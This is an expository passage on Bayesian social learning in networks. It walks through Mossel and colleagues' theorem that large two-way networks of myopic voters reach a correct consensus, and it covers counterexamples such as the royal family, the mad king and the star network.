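Wrong votes persist on the chain because yes-or-no signals often leave people exactly undecided. If signals vary smoothly in strength, so that exact ties have probability zero, a long enough chain of myopic Bayesians almost certainly ends up unanimous and right. Mossel and colleagues proved that the same holds for every large connected network with two-way links, including rings and grids. Their theorem is the closest equivalent of Condorcet's for such networks.

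### The theorem

Suppose n people form a connected network with two-way links. Everyone is a myopic Bayesian, and private beliefs are non-atomic, so no single value has positive probability. Then

P(everyone settles on the correct vote) ≥ q(n),

where q(n) tends to 1 as n grows. For a given n, q(n) depends only on how the signals are distributed in each state of the world.

q(n) doesn't depend on the shape of the network, so the guarantee holds even for the worst possible arrangement of n people. The theorem also applies when signals are weak, such as when no signal can move a private belief outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55.

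The guarantee covers everyone at once, which would be hard to achieve if people's errors were independent, as in the earlier example of a million people. On a two-way network with smooth signals, everyone who settles on a vote settles on the same one, so their errors coincide.

The proof first shows that people end up in agreement, and then that a large group is very unlikely to agree on a wrong answer.

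### Why everyone settles on the same vote

A Bayesian's belief today equals the average of the beliefs they might hold tomorrow. Someone who expected to be more confident of state 1 tomorrow, on average, should already be more confident today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges.

To see why, suppose Emma's belief in state 1 is now 0.4. The chance that it ever reaches 0.6 is at most 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, because otherwise her future beliefs would average more than 0.4. The chance that her belief climbs from 0.4 or below to 0.6 or above on k separate occasions is therefore at most (2/3)ᵏ, and the chance that it keeps doing so forever is zero. The same argument works for any other pair of levels, so her belief must approach a limit. If the limit is above one half, she votes 1 from some round on, and if it is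 below, she votes 0. She can keep switching forever only if the limit is exactly one half.

The next step uses the imitation principle from the discussion of the chain. Emma can always repeat her own last vote, so her accuracy never falls. She can also copy her neighbour Farid, and he can copy her, so the two are equally accurate in the long run. The same is true of every pair of neighbours, so everyone in the network has the same long-run accuracy.

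Suppose that, with probability 1 percent, Emma's belief settles at 0.4 or lower while Farid settles on the vote 1. Late in the process, Emma can recognise nearly all of these cases. She could vote 0 in them and copy Farid the rest of the time. When they differed, she would be right with probability at least 0.6 and he with probability at most 0.4, so her long-run accuracy would exceed his by at least about 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. But the two accuracies must be equal, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out any positive probability and any limit below one half. So if neighbours settle on different votes, both must be indifferent in the limit.

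Farid might also keep switching his vote forever. His belief then tends to one half, so he would lose no accuracy by voting 1 forever or 0 forever. Comparing Emma with a Farid who does the first, and then with one who does the second, shows that her belief must also tend to one half.

Mossel and Tamuz credit this agreement theorem, in roughly this form, to Gale and Kariv. They add that Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2009), in *Informational externalities and emergence of consensus*, corrected an error in the original proof and extended the result to strategic people.

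The theorem allows neighbours to disagree if they are indifferent, and with yes-or-no signals they sometimes do. Mueller-Frank, in *A General Framework for Rational Learning in Social Networks*, found that indifference between neighbours does not generally imply indifference across the whole network. In the chain of four people described earlier, for example, only the two in the middle are indifferent.

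Smooth private beliefs rule this out. Emma's log-odds in any round are the sum of two terms:

log-odds from her own signal + log-odds from her neighbours' votes.

Her signal can affect the second term only through her own past votes, which her neighbours have seen and may have responded to. Suppose she settles on a vote although her belief tends to one half. Her total log-odds then tend to zero, so her signal's log-odds must cancel the limit of the second term. Once everyone else's signals and her own sequence of votes are fixed, that limit is a single number, and a non-atomic signal has probability zero of matching it. There are only countably many sequences that eventually settle, since each has a finite beginning followed by the same vote forever, so the probability of a match across all of them is also zero.

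An indifferent person therefore never settles. By the comparison between Emma and Farid, the neighbours of someone who never settles are indifferent as well, so they never settle either, and neither do their neighbours. This leaves three possibilities for the network:

- everyone settles on the correct vote,
- everyone settles on the wrong vote,
- nobody settles, and all beliefs tend to one half.

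Nobody seems to have found an example of the last of these outcomes. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015), in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, consider it reasonable to conjecture that its probability is zero, but could not prove this. Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues (2012), in *Social Learning Equilibria*, proved it for groups where everyone knows everyone else's final action. On other two-way networks, the learning theorem at least implies that the probability approaches zero as the group grows.

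### How much an agreement reveals

If people announced probabilities instead of votes, agreement alone would be enough to show that they had pooled all their information. Mossel and colleagues proved that when people agree on a probability, by whatever process, it is the one they would have calculated from all their signals together.

To see why, consider all the cases in which a group agrees on 0.8. Emma's 0.8 already takes her own signal into account, so within these cases her signal gives no further information about the state. Its log-odds are therefore uncorrelated with the pooled probability, which is the probability based on everyone's signals together. The same is true of everyone else's signal, so the pooled probability is also uncorrelated with the sum of all the log-odds. But the pooled probability is an increasing function of that sum, and an increasing function of a quantity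 that varies is always positively correlated with it. The sum therefore can't vary, and the pooled probability must be 0.8 in all these cases.

The proof works only if the signals are independent given the state, because otherwise the log-odds don't add. So it doesn't apply to the earlier example of two people who each toss a coin and agree on one half.

A shared vote gives much less information than a shared probability. Everyone may vote 1 while their beliefs range from 0.51 to 0.99, and Gale and Kariv's result likewise establishes uniform actions but not uniform beliefs. It is still fairly simple to show that agreement leads to the truth if private beliefs are unbounded, meaning that some signals leave people arbitrarily close to certain.

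For example, when the candidate is bad (state 0), about 10 percent of the interviewers with normally distributed impressions are at least 99 percent sure of it after their own interview. For the whole group to wrongly vote to hire, all of these people would have to change their minds. Someone whose belief in state 1 starts at 0.01 or below has at most a 2 percent chance of ever reaching one half, by the same averaging argument as before. When someone like this does end up at one half or above, the candidate is good at least half the time. So at most about 1 percent of these people can be wrongly persuaded to hire, and a very large group can wrongly agree to hire at most about 1 percent of the time.

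For groups of limited size, Mossel and Tamuz give a formula. Choose any small number ε, and let h be the probability that a private belief is below ε when the state is 0. With signals that treat the two states alike, the probability that the group fails to agree on the truth is at most the larger of

2ε/(1 − ε) and 4/(nh).

With ε = 0.01, h is about 0.097 for the interviewers. A network of 2,000 of them therefore has at most about a 2 percent chance of failing, whatever its shape, compared with 16 percent for a single interviewer.

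If private beliefs are bounded, nobody starts out nearly certain, so the argument fails. For example, when no private belief is below 0.3, the formula's upper bound on the error is never below 86 percent. A proof that covers such signals has to use the structure of the network.

### Two distant people on an infinite grid

Mossel and Tamuz wrote in their survey that they knew of no short intuitive explanation for the general proof, but there is one for the infinite square grid. Mossel and colleagues later used it to introduce their work on strategic voters, and it works equally well for myopic ones. We set aside for now the possibility that nobody settles.

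All positions on the infinite grid are equivalent, so everyone has the same chance of having settled by a given round. There is a round T by which any particular person has settled with probability at least 99 percent, whichever state is true. The argument concerns only two people, Grace and Hugo, who live more than 2T steps apart, so it doesn't matter that many others will not have settled by then.

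Information travels one step per round, so a person's vote in round T can depend only on signals within T steps of them. The areas within T steps of Grace and Hugo don't overlap, so their votes in that round are independent given the state. Yet with probability at least 98 percent both have settled by then, and by the agreement theorem they have settled on the same vote.

Two independent votes can match this often only if each is nearly constant. Suppose the state is 1, and let r be the probability that Grace votes 1 in round T. Hugo votes 1 with the same probability, so they disagree with probability 2r(1 − r). If r were 0.7, they would disagree 42 percent of the time. Disagreement stays below 2 percent only if r is below about 0.01 or above about 0.99. So in state 1 nearly everyone votes the same way in round T, and the same reasoning applies to state 0.

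These nearly constant votes must also be the right ones. People's accuracy can't fall below that of their first votes, which is more than one half by a fixed amount. If they almost always voted 1 in both states, or 0 in both, they would be right only about half the time. So they must almost always vote 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Their accuracy gets as close to 1 as you like if the round T is late enough.

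The positions on an infinite chain are also equivalent, so the argument covers a chain with smooth signals. With yes-or-no signals, distant people on the chain still vote independently, but unlike with smooth signals, they often disagree.

On an irregular network, some people may settle much later than others, and there may be no single round by which everyone has probably settled. The general proof therefore needs a substitute for the grid's symmetry.

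### Networks seen from one person's position

The easy case is a network in which at least one person has many neighbours. That person sees many independent first votes and, as on the complete network, has an exponentially small chance of being wrong in the second round. By the imitation principle, everyone else's long-run accuracy is at least as high, however far they are from that person. For example, if first votes are right with probability 0.6 in each state, someone with a hundred neighbours is right with probability at least 0.979 in the second round, so everyone is right with at least that probability in the long run.

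Any counterexample to the theorem would have to be a network in which everyone has few neighbours. Suppose a network's long-run accuracy were only 0.7. With the same first votes, a person with six neighbours could follow the majority of the seven votes, their own included, and be right with probability 0.71. So nobody in that network could have more than five neighbours.

The proof compares such networks from the viewpoint of one marked person. A network with a marked person is called a rooted graph. If R is the greatest number of steps from the marked person out to which two rooted graphs match, the distance between them is 2⁻ᴿ, so graphs that match further out are closer. For example, a ring of 1,001 people matches an infinite chain out to 499 steps. As the ring grows, it approaches the infinite chain, which is its local limit.

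The limit can depend on who is marked. The limit of a growing chain is infinite in both directions if the marked person is in the middle, but in only one direction if that person is at the end.

If nobody has more than five neighbours, at most 26 people live within two steps of anyone, and they can be linked in only finitely many ways. The number of possible arrangements is also finite at every other distance. In any infinite list of such networks, each with a marked person, infinitely many must therefore match out to one step from that person, infinitely many of those must match out to two steps, and so on. The matching pieces fit together into a single network, which is the local limit of some selection from the list. Because every infinite list contains a selection with a limit, mathematicians call this set of rooted graphs compact.

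The argument for irregular networks uses compactness in place of the grid's symmetry. Everyone on the grid has the same view of the network. If an irregular network has few links per person, only finitely many views are possible out to any given distance, so some of them must recur many times.

This is also where the proof uses two-way links. If some links are one-way, the return route for information may keep getting longer through the list and be missing from the limit. Mossel and colleagues show that their theorem still holds if every link has a return route of at most L steps, where L stays fixed as the network grows.

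### The worst possible network

Suppose the theorem's counterpart for infinite networks were false. Then some infinite two-way networks with a bounded number of neighbours per person would have a long-run accuracy below 1. Let a be the lowest value that long-run accuracy can approach on such networks. Then a is above one half, because accuracy never falls below the accuracy of the first vote.

Some network has long-run accuracy exactly a. We can find one by taking a sequence of networks whose long-run accuracies approach a, marking one person in each, and passing to a local limit. What a person knows in round t depends only on the network within t steps. So if the marked person in the limit reaches some accuracy by round t, the marked person in every network that matches the limit out to t steps does too, and their accuracy can't fall afterwards. The limit's long-run accuracy is therefore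 at most a, and since no network has accuracy below a, it equals a.

Suppose a is 0.7. The plan is to show that somebody in this worst network must be right more than 70 percent of the time. This takes three nearly independent estimates of the state, each right about 70 percent of the time. Two would not be enough, because the person would have no reason to prefer either when they disagree, and would still be right 70 percent of the time overall.

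### Collecting three nearly independent estimates

Everyone in the worst network eventually arrives at the same final vote, which is right with probability 0.7. If nobody settles on a vote, everyone's belief tends to one half, so a coin toss is as accurate as anyone and can stand in for the final vote.

Any given person in the network can, after enough rounds, predict the final vote almost perfectly from what she has seen. But she has seen only the effects of signals within a certain distance of her, so these signals almost completely determine the final vote of the infinite network.

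Jonas lives far beyond that distance. By some round he has formed an estimate from the signals around him that is right with probability close to 0.7. Much later, he learns the final vote. Since that vote depends almost entirely on signals near Ines, it gives him a second estimate of the state, nearly independent of his first.

Ines was an arbitrary choice, so the signals near Jonas, or near anyone else, also almost completely determine the final vote. As with Grace and Hugo, this is possible only if the state itself determines the vote. The rest of the proof derives a contradiction from this.

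A third estimate requires someone who has two by a certain round and lives far enough from Ines. The argument about Jonas shows that every infinite network of this kind contains someone with two estimates, but that person might live near Ines, a problem that compactness solves.

The worst network contains an infinite sequence of people who live further and further apart. The views of the network from their positions have a local limit, which is another infinite two-way network. This limit therefore contains someone, say Karim, who has two nearly independent estimates by some round t. Whether he has them depends only on the network within t steps of him. The views from people in the sequence match the limit out to greater and greater distances, so exact copies of Karim's surroundings occur near infinitely many of them. The worst network thus has infinitely many people with two nearly independent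 estimates by round t, and some of them live as far from Ines as the argument requires. When one of these people learns the final vote, they have three estimates.

If three independent estimates are each right with probability a, their majority is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a).

At a = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. The estimates are only nearly independent, and each may be slightly less accurate than 0.7. If each is right with probability 0.69, and treating them as independent changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.02, then the majority is right with probability at least 0.771 − 0.02 = 0.751, which is still above 0.7.

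The person with the three estimates is therefore right more than 75 percent of the time, and by the imitation principle so is everyone else in the long run. This contradicts the assumption that the network's accuracy is 0.7. Any other value between one half and 1 leads to the same contradiction, since 0.55 would become 0.575 and 0.99 would become 0.9997. The worst accuracy must be 1, so everyone on such an infinite network learns the truth with probability 1.

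An estimate that is right 70 percent of the time overall may be more reliable in one state than in the other. The earlier hiring committee had this problem because its interviewers were right about 90 percent of good candidates but only 40 percent of bad ones. A majority vote among three of them would raise their average accuracy only from 65 to 66 percent. If two of them instead hire only when both are in favour, they are right about 81 percent of good candidates and 64 percent of bad ones, an average of 72.5 percent.

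Mossel and colleagues use the same trick in the proof. If three estimates have noticeable biases, at least two must be biased the same way on balance. A rule that accepts the answer those two favour only when both give it improves on either alone. A Bayesian does at least as well as any such rule without being told which one to use.

### Back to finite networks

If the theorem were false for finite networks, there would be larger and larger networks whose long-run accuracy never exceeded, say, 0.95. Nobody could have very many neighbours, because a well-connected person would raise everyone's accuracy above that level. If we mark one person in each network, then by compactness some subsequence of the networks has a local limit, which is infinite because the networks keep growing.

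Everyone in the infinite network learns the truth, so by some round T the marked person there is right with probability above 0.96. The finite networks in the selection eventually match the infinite one out to T steps, so their marked people see the same kinds of evidence and are equally accurate in round T. By the imitation principle, the long-run accuracy of these networks is above 0.96, which contradicts the assumption that it never exceeds 0.95.

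This shows that each person's accuracy tends to 1. The guarantee for the whole group then follows from agreement. A person is wrong in the long run if the whole group settles on the wrong vote, and half the time if nobody settles, so

1 − accuracy = P(everyone settles wrongly) + ½ · P(nobody settles).

If each person's accuracy is 0.96, the right-hand side is 0.04. The two kinds of failure together have probability at most 0.08, so everyone settles on the truth with probability at least 0.92. This probability approaches 1 as accuracy approaches 1.

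### What the theorem does not provide

The proof gives no way to calculate q(n). It assumes a list of failures exists and derives a contradiction from a limit, so it doesn't show how large a network must be for the probability of success to reach, say, 99 percent, or how many rounds of voting are needed. Mossel and colleagues note in their 2015 paper that their techniques give only asymptotic results and don't seem suited to finding a rate.

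On a complete network the error falls exponentially with the number of people, and the formula for unbounded beliefs gives a weaker guarantee on every two-way network. Neither result bounds how long people must talk on a sparse network. In a related model where people keep receiving new signals, *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) proves an upper limit on the slowest learner's speed that does not depend on the network's size or shape.

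The lack of a rate also matters for the assumption of smooth beliefs. Mossel and colleagues concede that real signals are arguably always discrete, but they argue that smooth distributions can approximate a wide range of them. The chain is a reason for some caution. Suppose its signals are right two thirds of the time and differ only very slightly in strength. The theorem applies however slight the differences are, so a long enough chain will almost surely learn. But q(n) depends on the signal distribution, and the proof does not rule out the required length, or the number of rounds, becoming enormous as the signals get closer to a plain yes or no.

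The theorem also assumes that people know how signals are distributed and the structure of the entire network, including who observes whom in places they will never see. They must make the correct inference from every vote, which may take an impractical amount of computation. Mossel and colleagues therefore present their later results as benchmarks rather than predictions.

In their 2015 paper, Mossel and colleagues suggest that people might need to know less about the network if they had correct prior probabilities for its possible structures. They believe their results extend to this case but didn't attempt a proof. People would still have to take the rest of the network into account.

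Li and Tan, in *Locally Bayesian learning in networks*, study people who each know only their neighbours and the links among them, and who reason as if nobody else existed. These people learn correctly if the network is a "social quilt", in which cliques join up like the branches of a tree. They fail if it contains interlinked circles, even when arbitrarily many of the signals are correct.

The square grid is full of overlapping loops, so the same piece of news can reach someone through two neighbours who are not linked to each other. A person who knows nothing about the wider network cannot tell that both neighbours got it from the same source. The Bayesians in Mossel and colleagues' theorem avoid counting the news twice because they know the whole grid.

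## The royal family and the mad king, where learning fails

The learning theorem for two-way networks no longer holds if some links run in only one direction. Mossel and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The royal family consists of five people who all observe one another. Everyone else, the public, forms a chain in which each person observes their immediate neighbours and all five royals. Only one royal observes anyone outside the family, a single member of the public, and this link makes the network strongly connected.

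### Five people whom everyone watches

Suppose everyone is a myopic Bayesian whose signal is right with probability 2/3. Lena, a member of the public, knows eight signals after the first round: her own, her two neighbours' and the five royals'. If all five royals are wrong, most of the signals she knows are wrong, so she votes wrongly in the second round even if her own signal and both her neighbours' are right. The rest of the public does the same. Four of the royals see only one another and have no reason to change their votes, and the fifth sees at most one right vote against the royals' five wrong ones.

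Later rounds don't help. Once the royals have voted unanimously, everyone can predict that the public will follow them whatever its signals, so the public's second votes carry no information. If the royals' unanimous vote is wrong, everyone stays wrong forever. The probability that all five royals start out wrong is (1/3)⁵ = 1/243, or about 0.4 percent, regardless of population size.

A majority of the royals is wrong much more often, with probability 51/243, or 21 percent. But if the royals split three to two, the wrong side leads by only one vote, which Lena's own signal and her neighbours' can outweigh. Her second vote then still depends on her signal, so information can keep moving along the chain.

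Exact ties matter on the chain without royals, but this failure does not depend on them. If the signals varied smoothly but only slightly in strength, five royal votes would still outweigh Lena's other evidence. Everyone would eventually agree, as the agreement theorem requires, but on the wrong answer.

The royal family also fails the weaker standard. In a large population, a count of the first votes is almost certain to give the correct answer, but a count of the final votes is wrong with probability at least 1/243.

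Each royal observes only four or five people. If the links were two-way, a royal with a million observers would also see a million first votes and would almost surely be right in the second round. Everyone else could then copy that royal. Because the network is strongly connected, the imitation principle still makes everyone equally accurate in the long run, but they can all be wrong together.

Without the link from the one royal to the public, the network would not be strongly connected, yet the outcome would rarely change. Mossel and colleagues conclude that strong connection is too weak a requirement. (They twice write "undirected" when describing this example, where they mean "directed".)

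### How a whole population can agree on a mistake

The public sees how each royal votes, but in a related example from Mossel and colleagues it learns only a group's joint decision. A hundred people form a Senate within a much larger population, and each person's signal is again right with probability 2/3. The senators share their signals and choose the more likely state, and then everyone else learns their decision.

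If a coin toss settles ties, the Senate is wrong about once in 3,200 cases. Its decision therefore gives a citizen odds of about 3,200 to 1, while the citizen's own signal gives odds of only 2 to 1. Every citizen therefore votes with the Senate, and everyone knows this. If the Senate is wrong and there are a million citizens, about 667,000 of them have signals that contradict it. Together these signals would show that the Senate is wrong, but no single signal is strong enough to change a citizen's vote.

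This can't happen if people keep announcing probabilities until they agree, because the agreed probability then reflects all their signals, as explained earlier. The royal family's network would therefore learn this way. Suppose the royals all have the same signal. If Lena's signal and her two neighbours' signals all contradict it, she announces odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the royals' answer. If all three match it, she announces 256 to 1. When people only vote, she votes for the royals' answer in both cases, so others can't tell the cases apart.

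### When a few people are nearly certain

The Senate can mislead everyone because private beliefs are bounded, so no citizen has strong enough evidence to defy it. Suppose instead that the citizens receive the normally distributed impressions from the hiring example, while the senators keep their yes-or-no signals. If the Senate decides to hire, a citizen will vote against hiring only if their own evidence against the candidate is stronger than 3,200 to 1. Among a million citizens, about 1,200 will have such evidence if the candidate is bad. If the candidate is good, the average is less than one, so usually nobody will dissent.

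Mossel and colleagues show more generally that if private beliefs are unbounded and signals are independent given the state, a large group that agrees on a vote is almost surely right, however it came to agree. They prove this by calculating in two ways how many people should be nearly certain when the group is wrong.

A person counts as convinced if their private belief in state 1 is below some small number ε. Let c be the overall probability that a person is convinced, and h the probability of this when the state is 0. Let e be the probability that the group fails to agree on 0 when the state is 0.

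- By the averaging argument used for the two-way networks, a convinced person has a probability below ε of being wrongly won over, that is, of ending up at one half or above when the state is 0.
- The state is 0 and the group fails to agree on it with probability e/2. In all these cases, every convinced person has been won over. The convinced share of the group therefore averages less than εc ÷ (e/2) = 2εc/e in these cases.
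- By the law of large numbers, the convinced share in a large group is almost always close to h when the state is 0. Unless failures are extremely rare, it must be close to h in those cases too.

The last two points are compatible only if h is at most about 2εc/e, which means that e is at most about 2εc/h. Convinced people are right with probability at least 1 − ε, so c is at most h/(2(1 − ε)). In a large group, e is therefore at most about

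ε/(1 − ε).

With unbounded beliefs, some people are convinced however small ε is, so the probability of failure tends to zero as the group grows.

The same comparison produces the formula given earlier for groups of limited size, the larger of 2ε/(1 − ε) and 4/(nh). In the original proof, this is an upper limit on the probability of failure. Mossel and Tamuz print it in their survey as an upper limit on the probability that the group is right, which must be a slip, because the formula tends to zero as n grows if we choose the best ε for each n.

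Mossel and Tamuz also show that in an infinite population, if all but a vanishing share of people agree on a vote, they are right with probability 1.

These results don't depend on the shape of the network, so strong connection is enough for learning if private beliefs are smooth and unbounded. The royal family then doesn't prevent learning in a large population, because some members of the public would have strong enough evidence to resist five unanimous royals.

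### Return paths of limited length

If beliefs are bounded, the learning theorem still covers one-way links under Mossel and colleagues' condition that every link has a return path of at most L steps, where L stays fixed as the network grows. On a two-way network, L is 1.

The royal family breaks this rule. Suppose the public is a chain of 1,000 people, and the only one a royal observes is at the left end. The person at the right end observes all five royals, but the path back to that person from four of them takes 1,001 steps: one to the royal who observes the public, one to the left end of the chain, and 999 along it. The path gets longer as the public grows, so no fixed L is large enough.

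Under the rule, if many people observe someone, then someone nearby observes many people. Suppose L is 3 and 1,000 people observe the same royal. All 1,000 must be within three steps of that royal. If nobody observed more than nine others, at most 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 people could be that close, so someone must observe at least ten. The larger the royal's audience, the more people someone must observe. A person who observes many others makes everyone accurate in the long run, just as on a two-way network.

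If nobody has a large audience and nobody observes many others, the compactness argument from the two-way case applies.

### People who plan ahead

So far, everyone has voted for the state that currently looks more likely. Mossel and colleagues (2015) study what happens if people also care about what they will learn later. In every round, each person earns 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one, and a reward t rounds from now counts λᵗ as much as one today, where the discount factor λ is between 0 and 1. People are practically myopic when λ is near 0 and very patient when it is near 1.

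A patient person's gain from voting against their own belief depends on how others respond, so Mossel and colleagues study Nash equilibria, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. They prove that at least one always exists, even on an infinite network.

They call a network (d, L)-egalitarian if it meets two conditions:

- nobody observes more than d others,
- whenever one person observes another, a path of observation leads back in at most L steps.

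The square grid, for example, is (4, 1)-egalitarian. The theorem holds for any fixed d, L, discount factor and smooth distribution of private beliefs, bounded or unbounded. On every infinite, strongly connected (d, L)-egalitarian network, everyone learns the truth with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium. On finite networks of this kind, the probability that everyone learns tends to 1 as the population grows, again in every equilibrium.

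Early votes are hard to interpret because people may have cast them to influence others. But Rosenberg and colleagues had already shown that any vote a person casts infinitely often must be the best one given everything that person eventually learns. Over time, people have less left to learn, so sacrificing a correct vote for information stops being worthwhile. With smooth beliefs, everyone then reaches agreement as before. The rest of the proof applies the compactness argument to people's strategies as well as to the network.

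The royal family shows that the second condition is still necessary. Mossel and colleagues construct an equilibrium on this network, with bounded beliefs and a fixed but sufficiently large royal family, in which even patient people vote honestly in the first round. Everyone will soon learn almost all they could hope to from the royals' first votes, so nobody can gain much by manipulating others. If all the royals are wrong, the public again follows them forever.

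The first condition is new. For myopic people on a two-way network, someone with many neighbours was the easy case, because the neighbours' first votes depended on their signals. Strategic neighbours may hide their signals, as the next example shows. That example depends on people revealing only their votes. According to Mossel and colleagues, Itai Arieli and Manuel Mueller-Frank found that strategic people learn on any network if their actions are rich enough to reveal their beliefs.

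### The mad king

All links in this network are two-way. A king is linked to a regent, to the members of his court and to each of the people. The regent is also linked to the members of a bureaucracy. The courtiers and the people are linked only to the king, and the bureaucrats only to the regent. The court and the bureaucracy have fixed sizes, and the bureaucracy is much larger than the court, while the number of people can grow without limit. The king's number of neighbours grows with the number of people, so no fixed d can bound it.

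Mossel and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the courtiers and bureaucrats vote honestly in the first two rounds and later follow the king and the regent. The others usually vote this way:

| Round | Regent | King | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows his own signal | Follows his own signal | All vote 0 |
| 2 | Uses the bureaucracy's first votes | Uses the court's first votes | All vote 0 |
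| 3 | Repeats his second vote | Copies the regent's second vote | Copy the king's second vote |
| 4 and later | Repeats his second vote | Repeats his third vote | Copy the king's third vote |

A threat deters the people from voting 1 in either of the first two rounds. If any of them does, the king will vote 1 in every later round, whatever he knows. Since the people observe only the king, they would then learn nothing more.

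Suppose Miriam, one of the people, has a signal for state 1. In this construction, such a signal makes state 1 about 73 percent likely, while a signal for 0 makes state 0 about 93 percent likely. If she votes 0 in the first round, she has only a 27 percent chance of being right. If she votes 1, she will learn nothing useful after the king's first vote. Using that vote and her own signal as well as possible, she will be right only about 87 percent of the time from then on. If she is patient, she does better to vote 0 and wait for what the king will learn from his court and the regent.

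In the second round she has less to gain from obeying. If she votes 1 now, she will still see the king's second vote, which reflects the court's opinion. Suppose that vote would let her be right 99 percent of the time. The bureaucracy's opinion, which reaches her one round later, can then raise her chance of being right by at most one percentage point in any round. If the king's first vote was also 1, she thinks state 1 is 88 percent likely, so voting 0 lowers her chance of being right in this round by 76 percentage points. She will obey only if the rounds in which she benefits together count at least 76 times as much as the present one, which requires a λ of at least about 0.987. The equilibrium therefore requires very patient people and a bureaucracy that knows much more than the court.

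Under these conditions, the people all vote 0 twice, whatever their signals, and copy the king from then on. The king therefore learns nothing from them, however many there are. If the bureaucracy's votes mislead the regent strongly enough, everyone ends up wrong, and the probability of this doesn't depend on the number of people.

With signals of this strength and a thousand bureaucrats, the regent's second vote is wrong with probability below 10⁻¹²⁴. The example proves that the theorem needs some condition beyond two-way links, but it gives no reason to expect frequent mistakes.

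### Why impatient people would have learned

People who are myopic or only moderately patient do learn on the mad king's network, because they vote honestly in the first round, which reveals their signals to the king.

Suppose Miriam gives probability b to the state she finds likelier. Voting against it costs her 2b − 1 in the current round. Her vote can't affect what she knows in the next round, because the king will see it only after he has cast his current vote. Any benefit starts two rounds from now, and it is at most 1 − b per round, because she could be right with probability b without learning anything more. She will therefore vote honestly, whatever the king threatens, if

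2b − 1 > (1 − b) · λ²/(1 − λ).

For b = 0.73, this holds whenever λ is below about 0.7. People with a signal for 0 are more confident, so they vote honestly too. If there are many people, the king is almost certain of the state by the second round, because he has seen an honest first vote from each of them. Since he can't keep voting against what he knows forever, he eventually settles on the right vote, and by the agreement theorem so does everyone else, which means that more patience can make people learn less on this network.

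The king probably wouldn't carry out his threat. Suppose Miriam votes 1, and the regent then lets the king know that the state is almost certainly 0. To punish her, the king would have to vote wrongly forever and would gain nothing from it. A Nash equilibrium allows such a threat because nobody ever tests it. A stricter concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, requires people to act in their own interest even after someone has departed from the expected behaviour. Mossel and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that their equilibrium meets this standard, but they suspect it doesn't.

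The positive theorem is unaffected, because every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. But if the suspicion is correct, the mad king doesn't show that a limit on the number of neighbours is necessary when threats have to be credible. Mossel and colleagues say they are far from characterising the networks on which strategic people can fail to learn. Their theorem doesn't cover Condorcet's case, the complete network, because each person's number of neighbours there grows with the population.

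## The star, where everything passes through one person

A star has one person at the centre and any number of outer people, each linked only to the centre. All links are two-way, so the learning theorem for Bayesians applies. But with the same network and signals, other ways of updating can make a large group no more reliable than a single voter.

In the examples below, Nadia is at the centre, 101 people surround her, and each first vote is right with probability 0.6 in either state.

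### Voting on a star

Suppose everyone is a myopic Bayesian, and private beliefs are non-atomic but differ only slightly in strength. After the first round Nadia has seen 101 independent votes, so her second vote is right with probability about 0.98. As on the complete network, her chance of error falls exponentially with the number of votes she sees. The outer people have seen only her first vote, which is no better than their own. In the third round they can use her second vote, which gives odds of more than 40 to 1, compared with about 3 to 2 from their own signals. So they all copy her, and the whole group is right with probability about 0.98.

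Under majority dynamics, if people don't count their own votes, the voting goes like this:

| Round | Nadia's vote | Outer people's votes | Count is right with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her own signal | Their own signals | 0.979 |
| 2 | Majority of the outer signals | Nadia's signal | 0.6 |
| 3 | Nadia's signal | Majority of the outer signals | 0.979 |
| 4 | Majority of the outer signals | Nadia's signal | 0.6 |

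The last two rows repeat forever. After an odd number of revisions the count has accuracy p, and after an even number its accuracy is close to 1 in a large star. (With an odd number of outer people, Nadia never faces a tie. A coin toss settles any tie in the first count.)

Even in the bad rounds, an observer who knew the network could find the answer by ignoring the 101 unanimous votes and looking at Nadia's. The star therefore retains information in Mossel and Tamuz's sense, although a majority count doesn't recover it. Mossel and colleagues proved that the count stays accurate under majority dynamics if every "social type" has many members. Two people are of the same type if they could swap places without changing the pattern of links. The star doesn't meet this condition because Nadia is the only member of her type.

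The result changes if people also count their own votes, as they did on the ring. An outer person who disagrees with Nadia then faces a tie, and if tied people keep their votes, no outer person ever switches. About 40 percent of them stay wrong, but in a large star the count is almost surely right.

The group's accuracy also depends on when people speak. *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* (2014) models people who speak one at a time in random order. Each person announces the majority opinion among neighbours who have already spoken, or their own signal if none have. On a complete network everyone copies the first speaker, so the group is right with probability p. On a star, outer people who speak before the centre have heard nobody, so they announce their own signals. The centre then adopts their majority view, and the remaining people copy the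 centre. The group is usually right unless the centre speaks very early. At p = 0.6 with a thousand outer people, it is wrong about 1.2 percent of the time.

### Averaging on a star

Suppose the group uses DeGroot averaging. Each person starts with their first vote, 0 or 1, and then repeatedly replaces their opinion with the plain average of all the opinions they see, including their own. Nadia gives each of the 102 opinions a weight of 1/102, while each outer person gives ½ to their own opinion and ½ to Nadia's. The opinions converge to a single number, and the group chooses 1 if that number is above one half.

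The process converges because people give some weight to their own opinions. Otherwise, Nadia's opinion and the average of the others' would swap places forever, much as the votes did. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, point out that a strongly connected network converges if even one person gives some weight to their own opinion.

The consensus is a weighted average of the first opinions, and a person's weight in it is their influence. Let sᵢ be person i's influence and Tᵢⱼ the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. If the group started from its second-round opinions instead of its first, it would reach the same consensus. The influences must therefore satisfy

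sⱼ = Σ sᵢTᵢⱼ, summing over i,

and add up to 1. Mathematicians call this list of influences the stationary vector of the weight matrix. People are influential if influential people give them weight.

On a star with m outer people, let c be the centre's influence and o the influence of each outer person. An outer person receives a weight of 1/(m + 1) from the centre and ½ from themselves, so

o = c/(m + 1) + o/2, which gives o = 2c/(m + 1).

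Since c + mo = 1, it follows that

c = (m + 1)/(3m + 1),

which tends to 1/3 as the star grows.

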